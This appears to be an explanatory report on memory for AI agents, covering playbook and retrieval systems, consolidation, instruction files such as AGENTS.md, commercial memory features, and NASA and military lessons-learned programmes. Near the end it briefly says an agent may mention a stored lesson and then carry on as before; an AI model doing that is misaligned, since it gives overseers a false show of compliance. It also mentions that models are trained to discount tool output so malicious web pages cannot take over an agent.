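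Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests in 2025 with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. Their AppWorld score averages results on single tasks and on whole groups of related tasks, across a normal and a harder set. It rose from 42.4 without memory to 59.4 when the reflector had correct solutions to the practice tasks, and to 57.2 when it did not. It reached 59.5 when the agent also kept learning during the test. Their headline improvement of 10.6% is ACE's average lead over rival methods, while the gain over the no-memory baseline is about 17 points. On 20 September 2025, ACE was close to the top of the public AppWorld leaderboard, where an IBM agent running on GPT-4.1 had 60.3. On two financial tests, average accuracy rose from 69.1% to 81.9% when correct answers were available for practice. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, improved from 54.2 to 65.8 on AppWorld's normal tasks.

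The agent built the AppWorld playbook by practicing on 90 tasks, which it could go through up to five times. In a speed test, building the playbook took a little over two and a half hours, about as long as an employee training session.

### Choosing what the next run reads

ACE and the basic version of Dynamic Cheatsheet place the whole playbook in the context. This ensures that nothing relevant is left out, but the agent has to process the whole playbook at every step. On AppWorld, an agent read about 366,000 tokens per task with ACE's playbook and about 172,000 without it. Cost rises less than the token count because model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from such a cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%.

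ReasoningBank selects lessons from the past task most similar to the new one. To find that task, its software converts each task description into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and picks the past task whose embedding is closest. It adds the lessons from that task to the agent's instructions, and the agent has to discuss at each step whether to use them. Once the task is over, the software adds the new lessons to the store without merging or pruning. Ouyang and colleagues kept this part simple on purpose, so that any improvement would come from the content of the lessons.

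The system raised success rates on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites modelled on real ones. The rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54.0% to 57.4%. One WebArena task asked for the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked at a list of recent orders and gave the latest date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it went to the full order history and found the correct date.

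On the shopping tasks, the agent did best with lessons from only one past task. It succeeded 49.7% of the time, compared with 39.0% with no memory and 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with lessons from two, three and four tasks. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' view that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones. Part of the reason may be that the second and third most similar tasks are often not very similar, while ACE's playbook comes from practice on the same kind of task as the test. Zhang and colleagues also found that capping the playbook at 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000 made almost no difference on the financial labelling task (78.6% and 78.3%). Together, these results suggest that more detail helps when it is relevant to the task, and that making notes longer does not help in itself.

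Selecting by similarity can also miss useful lessons. The lesson about looking up roommates in the phone contacts would also help an agent invite the user's brothers to dinner. A person who had learned it might well think of it then, but the software would probably retrieve something else, because a dinner invitation resembles tasks about restaurants and calendars more than one about payments.

### Consolidation between runs

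A lesson that a model writes straight after a task reflects only that task. Consolidation means merging, correcting and pruning the stored notes between runs. 机器之心 traces the idea to researchers at Letta, an AI company, and UC Berkeley, who proposed that a model use its idle time to reorganise the context it already has. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), this preparation gave better results on modified maths problems than sampling many answers in parallel, when both used the same number of tokens at answering time. At some token budgets, though, ordinary reasoning did slightly better. The problems involved no history of past work, so the results are only indirect evidence for consolidating lessons.

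Anthropic announced its version, called dreaming, at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a scheduled process reads past sessions and the memory stores, looks for patterns, and reorganises the stores. The customer can let it change the stores automatically or review the changes first. Reading many sessions together can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single session, such as a recurring mistake or a method that several agents arrived at separately.

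杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's research, that dreaming corrects errors in the notes, builds linked reference pages, arranges notes around particular goals, and fills gaps that earlier sessions left. It also moves the most valuable notes into a text that every new session loads at the start. This text has to stay short because a long one uses up the context and makes the model worse at following instructions.

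The same report uses a case from the video game *Pokémon Red* to show why the raw record matters. While playing, Claude wrote down the wrong position for a building, trusted the note and kept falling into the same trap. During dreaming, the model compared the note with the original session log, found the error and rewrote the note. Claude later got through that part of the game.

Without the log, the model could have compared the note only with other notes, which might have exposed a contradiction but would not have shown which note was true. ReasoningBank likewise stores the original trajectory with the lessons drawn from it. Luo and colleagues consider it an advantage of reflection that a stored lesson becomes independent of the noisy trajectory it came from. This gives the next run less to read, but nobody can check a lesson whose source is gone. Keeping the trajectory outside the context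 preserves the evidence while adding little to what later runs have to read.

Consolidation takes computation, and its benefit varies. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the same research, reports a test with 25 questions about company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria when it had both linked reference pages and a search tool, and 53% with search alone. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the pages did not clearly help.

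### Events, facts and procedures

A memory store holds notes about events, facts and procedures. In the expense claim from IBM's platform, the event is that the assistant tried to submit E-1042's claim with a HEIC receipt. The fact is that the claims procedure does not support HEIC files, and the procedure is the rule to convert unsupported receipts before submitting them. Researchers often call these three kinds episodic, semantic and procedural memory, after terms from psychology.

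Procedures and general facts tend to stay useful longer than records of events. In the *Pokémon* experiments, as 杨 describes them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately and had 413 files after 10,000 steps. Many of the files soon went out of date, and the model won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better with any notes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the difference in notes mattered.

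Events are still useful as evidence for the other kinds of memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents that derives procedures from stored episodes and links each procedure to the episodes behind it. The system also counts how often a procedure has succeeded (s) and failed (f), and estimates its reliability as s / (s + f). This formula gives a procedure that has worked once in one attempt the same estimate as one that has worked fifty times in fifty.

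The psychological terms make these files sound more like human memory than they are. Anthropic compares an agent's logs to the hippocampus, the part of the brain that captures experiences as they happen, and dreaming to the consolidation that happens largely during sleep. But dreaming changes only the files, unlike consolidation, which changes the brain itself.

"Procedural memory" is the most misleading of the terms. Psychologists use it for skills such as riding a bicycle, which people can perform without being able to state the rules, but an agent's procedural memory consists entirely of stated rules. It includes what the clerk could have written in a manual, but not the practised skill that made Safelite's installers faster over their first year.

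Wu and colleagues also use "transactive memory", the psychologists' term for a group's shared sense of who knows what. In their system it is a set of profiles that list each agent's specialities and success rates. Transactive memory helps people because colleagues know different things. But agents that run on the same base model differ only in their instructions, tools and notes, so a profile may record little more than which agent happened to get the easier tasks.

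Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, mostly don't use such terms. They sort an agent's notes into stable facts about the field, constraints from past failures, templates for methods that have worked, and an ordering of past cases from easy to hard. These names describe what the text is for without implying that the agent has acquired anything beyond the text.

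## Instruction files and memory features in commercial agents

Companies that sell agents have mostly chosen simpler forms of memory than research systems use. At the end of 2026, a typical product combines a file of instructions that people write with notes that the agent writes for itself. Coding agents have the most developed versions, probably because software teams already keep their text files in a shared repository that records every change and who made it.

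### Files that people write

An instruction file is a text file in a project that an agent reads at the start of a run. OpenAI released the common format, AGENTS.md, in August 2025 and handed it to a body within the Linux Foundation later that year (Vaughan, *Agent Instruction Files*, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own file, CLAUDE.md, and since 18 September 2026 has also read AGENTS.md in projects without one, according to Anthropic's changelog. The Copilot coding agent accepts both names, along with formats of its own (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). Cursor, the coding tool now called Grok Build, still had a separate format in May 2026.

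Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends verifiable instructions, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes". It suggests adding a line to the instruction file when Claude repeats a mistake or when a new teammate would need the same information, so the file as described resembles a manual for new employees.

A file's location determines whom it covers. In Claude Code, a company can install one file for everybody, each user can keep a personal one, and a project's file reaches the whole team through the repository. Claude Code joins all the files that apply and loads them from broadest to most specific. If two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also joins its files, from the project's top folder down to the current one. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the files nearest the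 current folder take precedence because they come last, and Codex stops adding files by default once they total 32 KiB (several thousand words).

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active code repositories on GitHub. An AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md instruction file was in the top folder of 26.3% of them, and of 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. Language models classified the statements in a sample, and on average about 53% of a project's statements were rules, 30% descriptions and 18% references such as commands. The split is approximate because a human reviewer agreed with the models only 82–83% of the time about which statements were rules and which were descriptions.

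About three-quarters of the instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of them. An experienced employee who warns a newcomer not to change some code can usually explain what went wrong last time. An agent or a new colleague who has only the rule cannot easily judge whether the present case is an exception.

### Notes that agents write

Claude Code also has auto memory, which is on by default. While it works, Claude saves notes such as build commands, debugging insights and the user's corrections if it judges they would be useful in a later conversation. It keeps a short index, MEMORY.md, and moves the details into separate files by topic. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the topic files only when it needs them. The notes stay on one machine,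 so a colleague on the same project doesn't get them.

Codex has a similar feature. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive*, gives the example of a programmer who tells Codex mid-session not to use a certain risky function in finished code. Without memory, the correction is lost when the conversation ends. With memory on, Codex summarises past sessions in the background and writes the results to a folder on the user's computer, according to *How memory works in Codex CLI* by Mem0, a company that sells memory software. Codex first extracts notes from individual sessions, then consolidates them. Because the notes are in one person's folder, they are closer to that person's own notebook than to the "institutional knowledge" in Vaughan's subtitle. OpenAI's *Memories* states that the feature is off by default and was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom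 or Switzerland at launch.

Developers who build their own agents can use Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a more basic component. Claude requests operations such as viewing, creating, editing or deleting a file, and the developer's software carries them out. The tool comes with an instruction for Claude to check the memory folder before doing anything else. In Anthropic's example, Claude has a customer-service ticket to answer and learns from a guidelines file in the folder to address customers by their first names. Anthropic leaves the storage, size limits and expiry of files to the developer. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running customers' agents, adds dreaming between sessions.

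General-purpose assistants remember more about the user than about the work. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude used to write a daily summary of what it had learned, but in July 2026 Anthropic replaced this with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Since August, users have been able to edit or delete each entry in their settings, and Claude leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user opts in. OpenAI launched a comparable memory feature in ChatGPT in 2024.

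| Feature | Who writes | Who can read | When it loads | Limits | How a person checks or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md in Codex | People | The project team; one user for a personal file | Start of each session | 32 KiB in total by default | Edit the file |
| CLAUDE.md in Claude Code | People | One user, a project team or an organisation | Start of each session; files in subfolders when Claude works there | None fixed; Anthropic advises under 200 lines | Edit the file, or open it with the `/memory` command |
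| Instruction files in GitHub Copilot | People | The project team | When the agent works on the project | Files in subfolders cover only part of the project | Edit the file |
| Auto memory in Claude Code | Claude | One machine, one repository | Index at the start; topic files on demand | First 200 lines or 25 KB of the index | `/memory`, a dialog in the VS Code editor, or any text editor |
| Memories in Codex | Codex, in the background | One user's machine | In later sessions | Off by default | Open the files; switch the feature off in settings |
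| Claude API memory tool | Claude | Whoever the developer allows | Claude checks the folder before each task | The developer sets them | Through the developer's own storage |
| Claude Managed Agents | Claude, during tasks and in scheduled consolidation | The customer's agents | Most valuable notes at the start | Consolidation keeps the opening text short | The customer can review changes before they take effect |
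| Claude's assistant memory | Claude | One user | During conversations | On by default for personal plans, off for Team and Enterprise | Edit or delete entries in settings |

When an agent's notes are shared more widely, a remark can turn up where nobody expects it. Many people see what Claude writes in the messaging service Slack, and some of its notes come from conversations that others did not take part in. Since 10 September 2026, Claude has kept separate notes for each public channel and no longer recalls those it saved in other public channels, although notes for the whole workspace are still shared. This reduces the risk of exposing a remark unexpectedly, but it also takes away a useful ability that long-serving employees have. They can hear of a problem in one department and remember it when another department has the same problem.

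### Why products keep instructions and memories apart

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to install software packages with pnpm instead of npm. If the developer asks Claude to remember this, Claude saves it in auto memory. If the developer asks Claude to add it to CLAUDE.md, it becomes a rule for the whole team once the change reaches the repository. Colleagues can see who proposed the rule and object to it. An instruction therefore records something a person decided, while a memory may record only the agent's interpretation. For example, the developer might have meant to use pnpm only for this project, or only that afternoon.

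OpenAI likewise advises Codex users to keep required team guidance in AGENTS.md or other documents in the repository, and not to rely on memories alone for rules that must always apply. An employer would expect a veteran employee to remember such rules without a reminder, and values the veteran partly for that reason.

An agent may not follow even an instruction file. Anthropic says Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a company has to use permission settings or a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point.

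In practice, though, instruction files strongly affect what agents do. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway.

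Xu and Wu attribute this to the way each text reaches the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as part of a user's message, while the existing code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a malicious web page cannot take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu gave existing code priority in a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, 91.4% of choices followed the code. They did not test memories, but the result suggests a good reason to review an agent's guesses before adding them to an instruction file, where a wrong guess could override plain evidence to the contrary.

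The line between instructions people write and notes the agent writes is less firm than the documentation suggests. Claude Code and Codex both have an `/init` command that tells the agent to read the project and draft an instruction file. Zarzycki found traces of such a command in 15.8% of projects' instructions, and 36.4% had a later edit signed by a coding agent. These marks don't show which words the agent wrote, and many tools leave none. Even so, given these figures, a fair number of people probably now approve their instruction files more than they write them.

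### LinkedIn's shared playbooks

When agents keep their notes on individual machines, each programmer has a separate memory. *Context Engineering at LinkedIn* (Prakash, 2026), a software conference presentation, describes a central system that LinkedIn built instead. The system, called Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools, gives coding agents access to the company's procedures, internal code search and runbooks, which are step-by-step guides to handling known problems. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside tools and data sources.

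When an internal service at such a company starts to fail, a model trained on public code can apply general debugging skills, but its training didn't cover the company's monitoring pages or which team's runbook applies. With a shared system, the agent can request the runbook, search the internal code and continue. An instruction file would be hard to use for this at LinkedIn's scale. The company reports that the system has automated more than 600 workflows, and if each needed only 500 words of guidance, the guidance would total more than 300,000 words. Loading all of it in every run would be expensive, and almost none of it would be relevant to the task.

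By LinkedIn's own account, the system raised productivity by 20% with no loss of reliability. Because the system provides search and other tools as well as playbooks, even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much the written procedures contributed. Of these products, the system comes closest to a store of firm-specific human capital. A new agent can also use it immediately, whereas a new engineer might need months to find out which runbooks exist.

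### Whether instruction files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the main controlled study, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They gave agents real programming tasks from GitHub and ran the projects' tests on the resulting code. The first set had 300 tasks from well-known Python projects without instruction files, and the second had 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such files. The agents were Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each attempted the tasks without an instruction file and with one that a model had generated by the agent maker's recommended method. On the second set, each also attempted the tasks with the developers' own file.

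| Comparison with no file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | p-value | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file | 300, well-known projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | 20% |
| Model-written file | 138, less familiar projects | −2% | 0.37 | 23% |
| Developer-written file | 138, less familiar projects | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to 19% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the file had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. None of the three changes meets that standard. But the increases in cost from model-written files were clearly real. On the less familiar projects, a Claude Code task cost an average of $1.15 with no file, $1.33 with a model-written file and $1.30 with a developer-written one.

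The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never when the file did not. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which accounts for much of the cost. Overviews of the project's structure, which agent makers recommend, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Instruction files written by developers did better than those written by models when Gloaguen and colleagues compared the two directly (p = 0.038). This could be because a model drafting a file from the repository mostly records what the next agent could read there for itself, while a developer may know things that the code does not reveal. Files from stronger models were no better overall, raising the weaker agents' success by 2% on one set of tasks and lowering it by 3% on the other. This fits the explanation,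 since greater ability would not help much if the missing information was never in the repository. However, the evidence that developers' files are better comes from 138 tasks in a single programming language, and Claude Code did not benefit from those files at all.

By contrast, an earlier study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), found that agents with a file produced about 20% less output text on average, and their mean time per task fell from 163 to 130 seconds. These measurements cover only efficiency, so they don't show whether the faster work was still correct.

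Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models in 288 runs on tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. When the agents could instead look up reference pages as needed, Claude Code passed 55.6% and Codex 52.9%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with only 17 tasks the experiment could have missed a large effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting an improvement of 30 percentage points.

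Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because each tested only one family of agents, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. The point about tasks is sound, but it does not explain the disagreement very well, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents from three companies.

Khatri's study examined runs that narrowly failed. In one, the agent had to renew login tokens in advance, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built a whole optimisation step but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill at the task, not knowledge of the project. If that holds more widely, written memory can supply a clerk's facts and procedures, but the practised skill still has to come from the base model.

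One project's file did contain a useful warning, the kind a colleague gives on somebody's first day, that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67, and the mean time per task fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards.

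*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects that had already adopted coding agents. Development sped up whether or not a team had written configuration files for its agents, but the drop in code quality occurred almost entirely in projects without these files. Careful teams are more likely both to write such files and to catch bad code, which the paper notes may explain part of the pattern.

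Most of the controlled experiments measure whether code passes tests, which is only part of what teams want from an instruction file. In Zarzycki's census, 36.7% of the files with rules about commit messages (the notes that accompany each change) required a particular format. Following such a rule saves a reviewer some work but doesn't help the agent pass more tests. The experiments also provide little evidence about learning on the job. The model-written files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested came from a single reading of the repository, before the agent had attempted any task in it, so they contained no lessons from earlier runs.

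## What military and NASA lessons-learned systems achieved

Armed forces faced a version of the agent's problem long before AI agents existed. They regularly move people to new posts, so whoever dealt with a difficulty in one exercise has often left before the next. NASA had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tripled its number of projects while experienced staff were retiring or leaving for industry. Both had people write down lessons for others to read, and auditors later checked how well this worked.

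A lesson can sit in a database for years without affecting anyone's work. In 1993, an Air Force report on the American operation in Somalia noted that earlier exercises and operations had already produced written lessons on almost every problem that came up there. The report's complaint was that "we end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results." The complaint appears in *Military Training* (1995), one of several audits of lessons-learned systems by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

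### Recorded and learned

NASA defined a lesson learned as knowledge or understanding gained by experience. According to GAO's *NASA* (2002), the lesson also had to be significant, factually correct and applicable to a specific design, process or decision. A database entry can meet all these conditions without anybody changing how they work. Army guidance from the 1990s went further, calling for a way to test whether a corrective action had solved the problem. By that standard, a lesson is learned only once practice has changed and someone has checked that the change works. Until then, some armed forces call it a "lesson identified".

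Getting that far takes six stages, illustrated here by the expense claim from IBM's platform. Someone has to collect the experience (the log of the failed HEIC submission), validate the lesson (confirm that the claims procedure rejects HEIC files), store it, distribute it to whoever handles the next claim, and apply it by converting the receipt first. The last stage is to verify the result, for example by checking whether repeated submissions have stopped. A valid lesson can still fail at this stage if the assistant knows that HEIC files cause trouble but keeps submitting them.

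### The American armed forces

After an exercise, a US Army unit holds an after-action review to discuss what it meant to do, what happened, why, and what to do differently. At the large training centres, observers and electronic instruments record the exercise, so the discussion does not depend on memory alone. A written after-action report sets out the successes, problems and recommended actions. Since 1986, the Center for Army Lessons Learned has collected such observations, looked for trends and published them in bulletins and newsletters.

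The other services and the Joint Staff, which coordinates them, had their own programmes, with no common rules. Marine units had to submit a report after exercises at their main training centre, and units in joint exercises had to send one to the Joint Staff. The Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS) has since replaced the joint database of that time, the Joint Universal Lessons Learned System.

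From December 1993 to December 1994, GAO auditors read the services' rules and individual lessons in the databases, followed up on samples of problems marked for correction, and interviewed programme managers, training observers and unit leaders. They found that many lessons had never reached a database. The Marine Corps received only about half of the reports it required. One Air Force command collected five lessons from all its exercises and operations in 1991. A wing under that command didn't know it was supposed to send lessons to the command. The wing's own database included a warning that radar systems had identified friendly aircraft as hostile.

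The Navy rejected new lessons that resembled old ones. This kept its database tidy, but nobody could use it to find out how often a problem came back. Only the Army routinely analysed its lessons for trends, perhaps partly because its centre had about 25 analysts, while the Marine Corps programme had four full-time staff.

Few people looked for lessons. Another Air Force command had more than 4,000 of them at its headquarters and received about one request a week in 1994. A Marine who had worked at a headquarters for over a year knew of nobody who had used the lessons database. Some naval officers said they did not need theirs because they relied on newsletters, messages and conversations with their counterparts on other ships. GAO objected that such informal knowledge does not provide continuity when people are periodically reassigned.

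The services were also poor at checking whether problems had gone away. The Navy did not require a check, and only two of the four Air Force commands that GAO contacted had a procedure for one. Regional commanders seldom used exercises to test earlier fixes, because nobody required it and they had too little time to study past problems before planning the next exercise. The Joint Staff let senior officials close a problem based on their own judgment that the fix had worked. Staff had too little training on the system that schedules military transport, a problem that Joint Staff officials said had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s.

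The audit may make the programmes look worse than they were, since solved problems stop appearing in reports. But several of the recurring problems were dangerous. In 1990 and 1991, the services had trouble sending each other air tasking orders, which coordinate aircraft on a mission, and they had trouble with these orders again in Haiti in 1994.

### NASA's database

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System began on paper in 1992 and went online in 1994, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). By early 2002, it held more than 900 lessons. NASA directed programme and project managers to consult it before major milestones and to submit significant lessons. Staff screened each submission, but nobody reviewed a lesson again once it was in the database. The office in charge counted visits and searches, but not how often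 projects applied a lesson.

NASA's lessons-learned system was close to a test of whether written lessons can replace years on the job. NASA managers used to gain considerable first-hand experience before running a programme. Under the 1990s policy of building spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper", less experienced managers led many projects, and NASA officials told GAO that written lessons had become more important as a result.

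The loss of Mars Observer, launched in 1992, taught NASA that it was important for a spacecraft to report on its own condition during critical moments. NASA did not apply this lesson to the Mars Polar Lander, which cost $113 million to develop and had no means of sending such data while it entered the atmosphere and landed. The lander disappeared during its landing in 1999. The data would not have saved it, since the likely cause was that its engines shut down too early, but investigators would have had better evidence of what went wrong.

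In June and July 2001, GAO sent a questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 115 replied. Before the survey, 27% had not known that NASA's lessons-learned database existed, and only 23% had submitted a lesson in the previous two years. NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time, according to 58%, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. The managers learned mainly from project reviews, briefings and talking to colleagues.

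Managers gave practical reasons for this. A project official said it took about two weeks to go through the lessons in the database. Others feared that admitting mistakes would harm their careers. "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up," one wrote. When GAO asked how to improve matters, the most popular suggestion was mentoring, in which experienced people pass on lessons in person.

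A decade later, the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of the 32 science and space-flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and 28 responded. Sixteen had used the database, but only six called it useful, and twelve had contributed to it. One manager said the team had found nothing useful in it, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". NASA had also loosened its rules in 2007, so that managers had to record lessons only when a project closed. If a project had changed managers, the last one would have had trouble recording what the first had learned.

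NASA centers that received more money did not always contribute more lessons. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 over three years and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, though some of Glenn's money paid for work on behalf of the whole agency. The inspector general doubted that the system was worth its roughly $750,000 annual cost. NASA's Chief Engineer disagreed but conceded that the benefits were hard to quantify, and agreed to appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer to draw up a new strategy.

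Both audits measured how much people used the systems and what they thought of them, so neither would reveal an accident that a lesson had prevented. They could also miss learning that happened outside the database. One manager told the NASA Office of Inspector General that the team had applied its lessons to the next satellite in the same series but had not entered them because they would be no use to any other project. Many of the lessons that were in the database had not changed practice.

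### The foam strikes before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), senior safety managers did not use NASA's lessons database when making decisions. The board describes use of the database as strictly voluntary for managers, although NASA's rules directed them to consult it, which suggests the rules had little effect in practice.

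But NASA lost Columbia even though its engineers knew that foam came off and that the shuttle's design did not allow for this. Shuttles had come home after earlier strikes, and NASA treated each return as evidence that the design could tolerate the damage. In October 2002, a large piece hit part of a booster rocket. Managers gave this incident a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Scott Sagan, wrote that the shuttle programme had turned "the experience of failure into the memory of success". NASA had treated damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets the same way before the seals failed and destroyed the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

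A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. If a flaw destroyed one flight in a hundred on average, there would still be about a 42% chance (0.99⁸⁷) of completing the 87 missions between the two accidents without a loss.

An agent that rates procedures by their past success can make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues score a procedure by the share of its uses that succeeded. Flying with loose foam would have had a perfect score, because it had not yet caused a flight to fail. An office agent could likewise skip the check for duplicate payments fifty times in a row without paying anything twice.

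An organisation can change its practice in response to a lesson and later undo the change. NASA reorganised the shuttle programme after Challenger to improve communication and oversight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that later management decisions had reversed these changes. Checking once that a change works is therefore not enough if the organisation keeps changing.

### Programmes that changed what people did

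The clearest success in the military audits is the Army's work on friendly fire. The Army analysed incidents at its National Training Center from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to correct the causes. GAO reports that friendly-fire incidents there fell by more than 50%. The drop is measured from 1990, so some of it may have come before the plan. The Gulf War had also drawn attention to the problem. According to GAO's *Army Training* (1993), when the fighting broke out, Army officials tried to fix training weaknesses that could lead to such incidents, and most of these weaknesses had been on record for two years.

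The US Navy's nuclear programmes went further in building lessons into the work. Two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a safety programme with new certification requirements. The Navy limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed an independent recertification, so captains did not have to search a database for the lesson. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a hook or permission setting that the harness enforces whatever the model outputs.

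Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied it. It records the reasons behind every technical requirement, whereas most of the agent instructions in Zarzycki's census give no reason. It had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about NASA's Challenger accident. But Naval Reactors, one of the best examples of written memory, also takes care to keep experienced people. Its director serves for at least eight years, and key headquarters staff rotate through the field to stay familiar with operations. The board chose Naval Reactors as a model of safety, so its record cannot show how often such methods succeed.

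Businesses can give people a stronger reason to look for lessons. According to GAO, every Ford plant has to raise its productivity by 5% a year, so its managers need the ideas in the company's database of suggested practices. Experts check each practice for accuracy. GAO does not say how much of the productivity improvement came from the database.

### What changes when the reader is an agent

| Stage | Difficulties in the military and at NASA | The same stage for agents |
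|---|---|---|
| Collect | People did not send reports, or feared admitting mistakes | The harness can record every run, but only what the agent observed |
| Validate | NASA screened a lesson once, on entry | A model often judges its own work and can mistake the cause of a failure |
| Store | The Navy discarded repeats; NASA kept lessons indefinitely | Merging similar notes saves space but can hide how often a problem recurs |
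| Distribute | Few people searched the databases | The harness can put a lesson into every run |
| Apply | Army schools kept no record of what they changed | The agent may ignore a lesson, but its trajectory usually shows this |
| Verify | Commanders seldom tested fixes | Developers can run the same task with and without the lesson |

Agents have the largest advantage in distributing lessons. A harness can load a lesson without waiting for anyone to search for it, and a model can read in minutes what took a NASA project two weeks. But the lesson may not be relevant, and tests of ReasoningBank suggest that less relevant lessons can make an agent do worse. An agent can also treat a lesson as a formality, mentioning it in its reasoning and then carrying on as before.

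NASA's managers held back their worst lessons partly to protect their careers. An agent has no career to protect, and the harness logs failed runs as well as successful ones. But the agent may still fail to recognise a failure. When a model judges its own runs, as in ReasoningBank, it will store some failures as successes by mistake.

The comparison is least reliable for verification, because an agent may repeat the same work far more often than NASA did. The shuttle flew fewer than 120 missions in 22 years, and many NASA managers considered their projects unique. An agent might process 10,000 expense claims. A mistake it makes in 1% of them would occur about 100 times, enough for a developer to see whether a new lesson reduces the number. The developer can also often test a lesson by repeating the agent's task in a test environment, which NASA could not do with a Mars landing. Poor results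 at NASA are therefore a weak reason to expect poor results from an agent's notes about routine claims.

However, a NASA manager who never opened the database could still ask a colleague or remember an earlier project. If the harness fails to retrieve a lesson, the agent has only its training and whatever it can find during the run. Some of a veteran clerk's valuable knowledge also concerns events as rare as NASA's, such as the bankruptcy of a main supplier. An agent's store can hold a note about the last time this happened, but a firm may have to wait years to find out whether the note is any good.

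## How much agents improve when they can read their own notes

The third premise is that an agent does better on later runs when it can read its notes from earlier ones. This is the easiest of the six premises to test, because a developer can compare the agent's scores with and without the notes. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found that notes help. The benefit varied a great deal with the model and the tasks, and careless comparisons could exaggerate it.

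### Measuring the gain

A high score does not show that an agent has learned anything. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, observes that an agent can complete 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. What matters is the gain over the no-memory baseline. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on task t as:

gₜ = rₜ(with memory) − rₜ(without memory)

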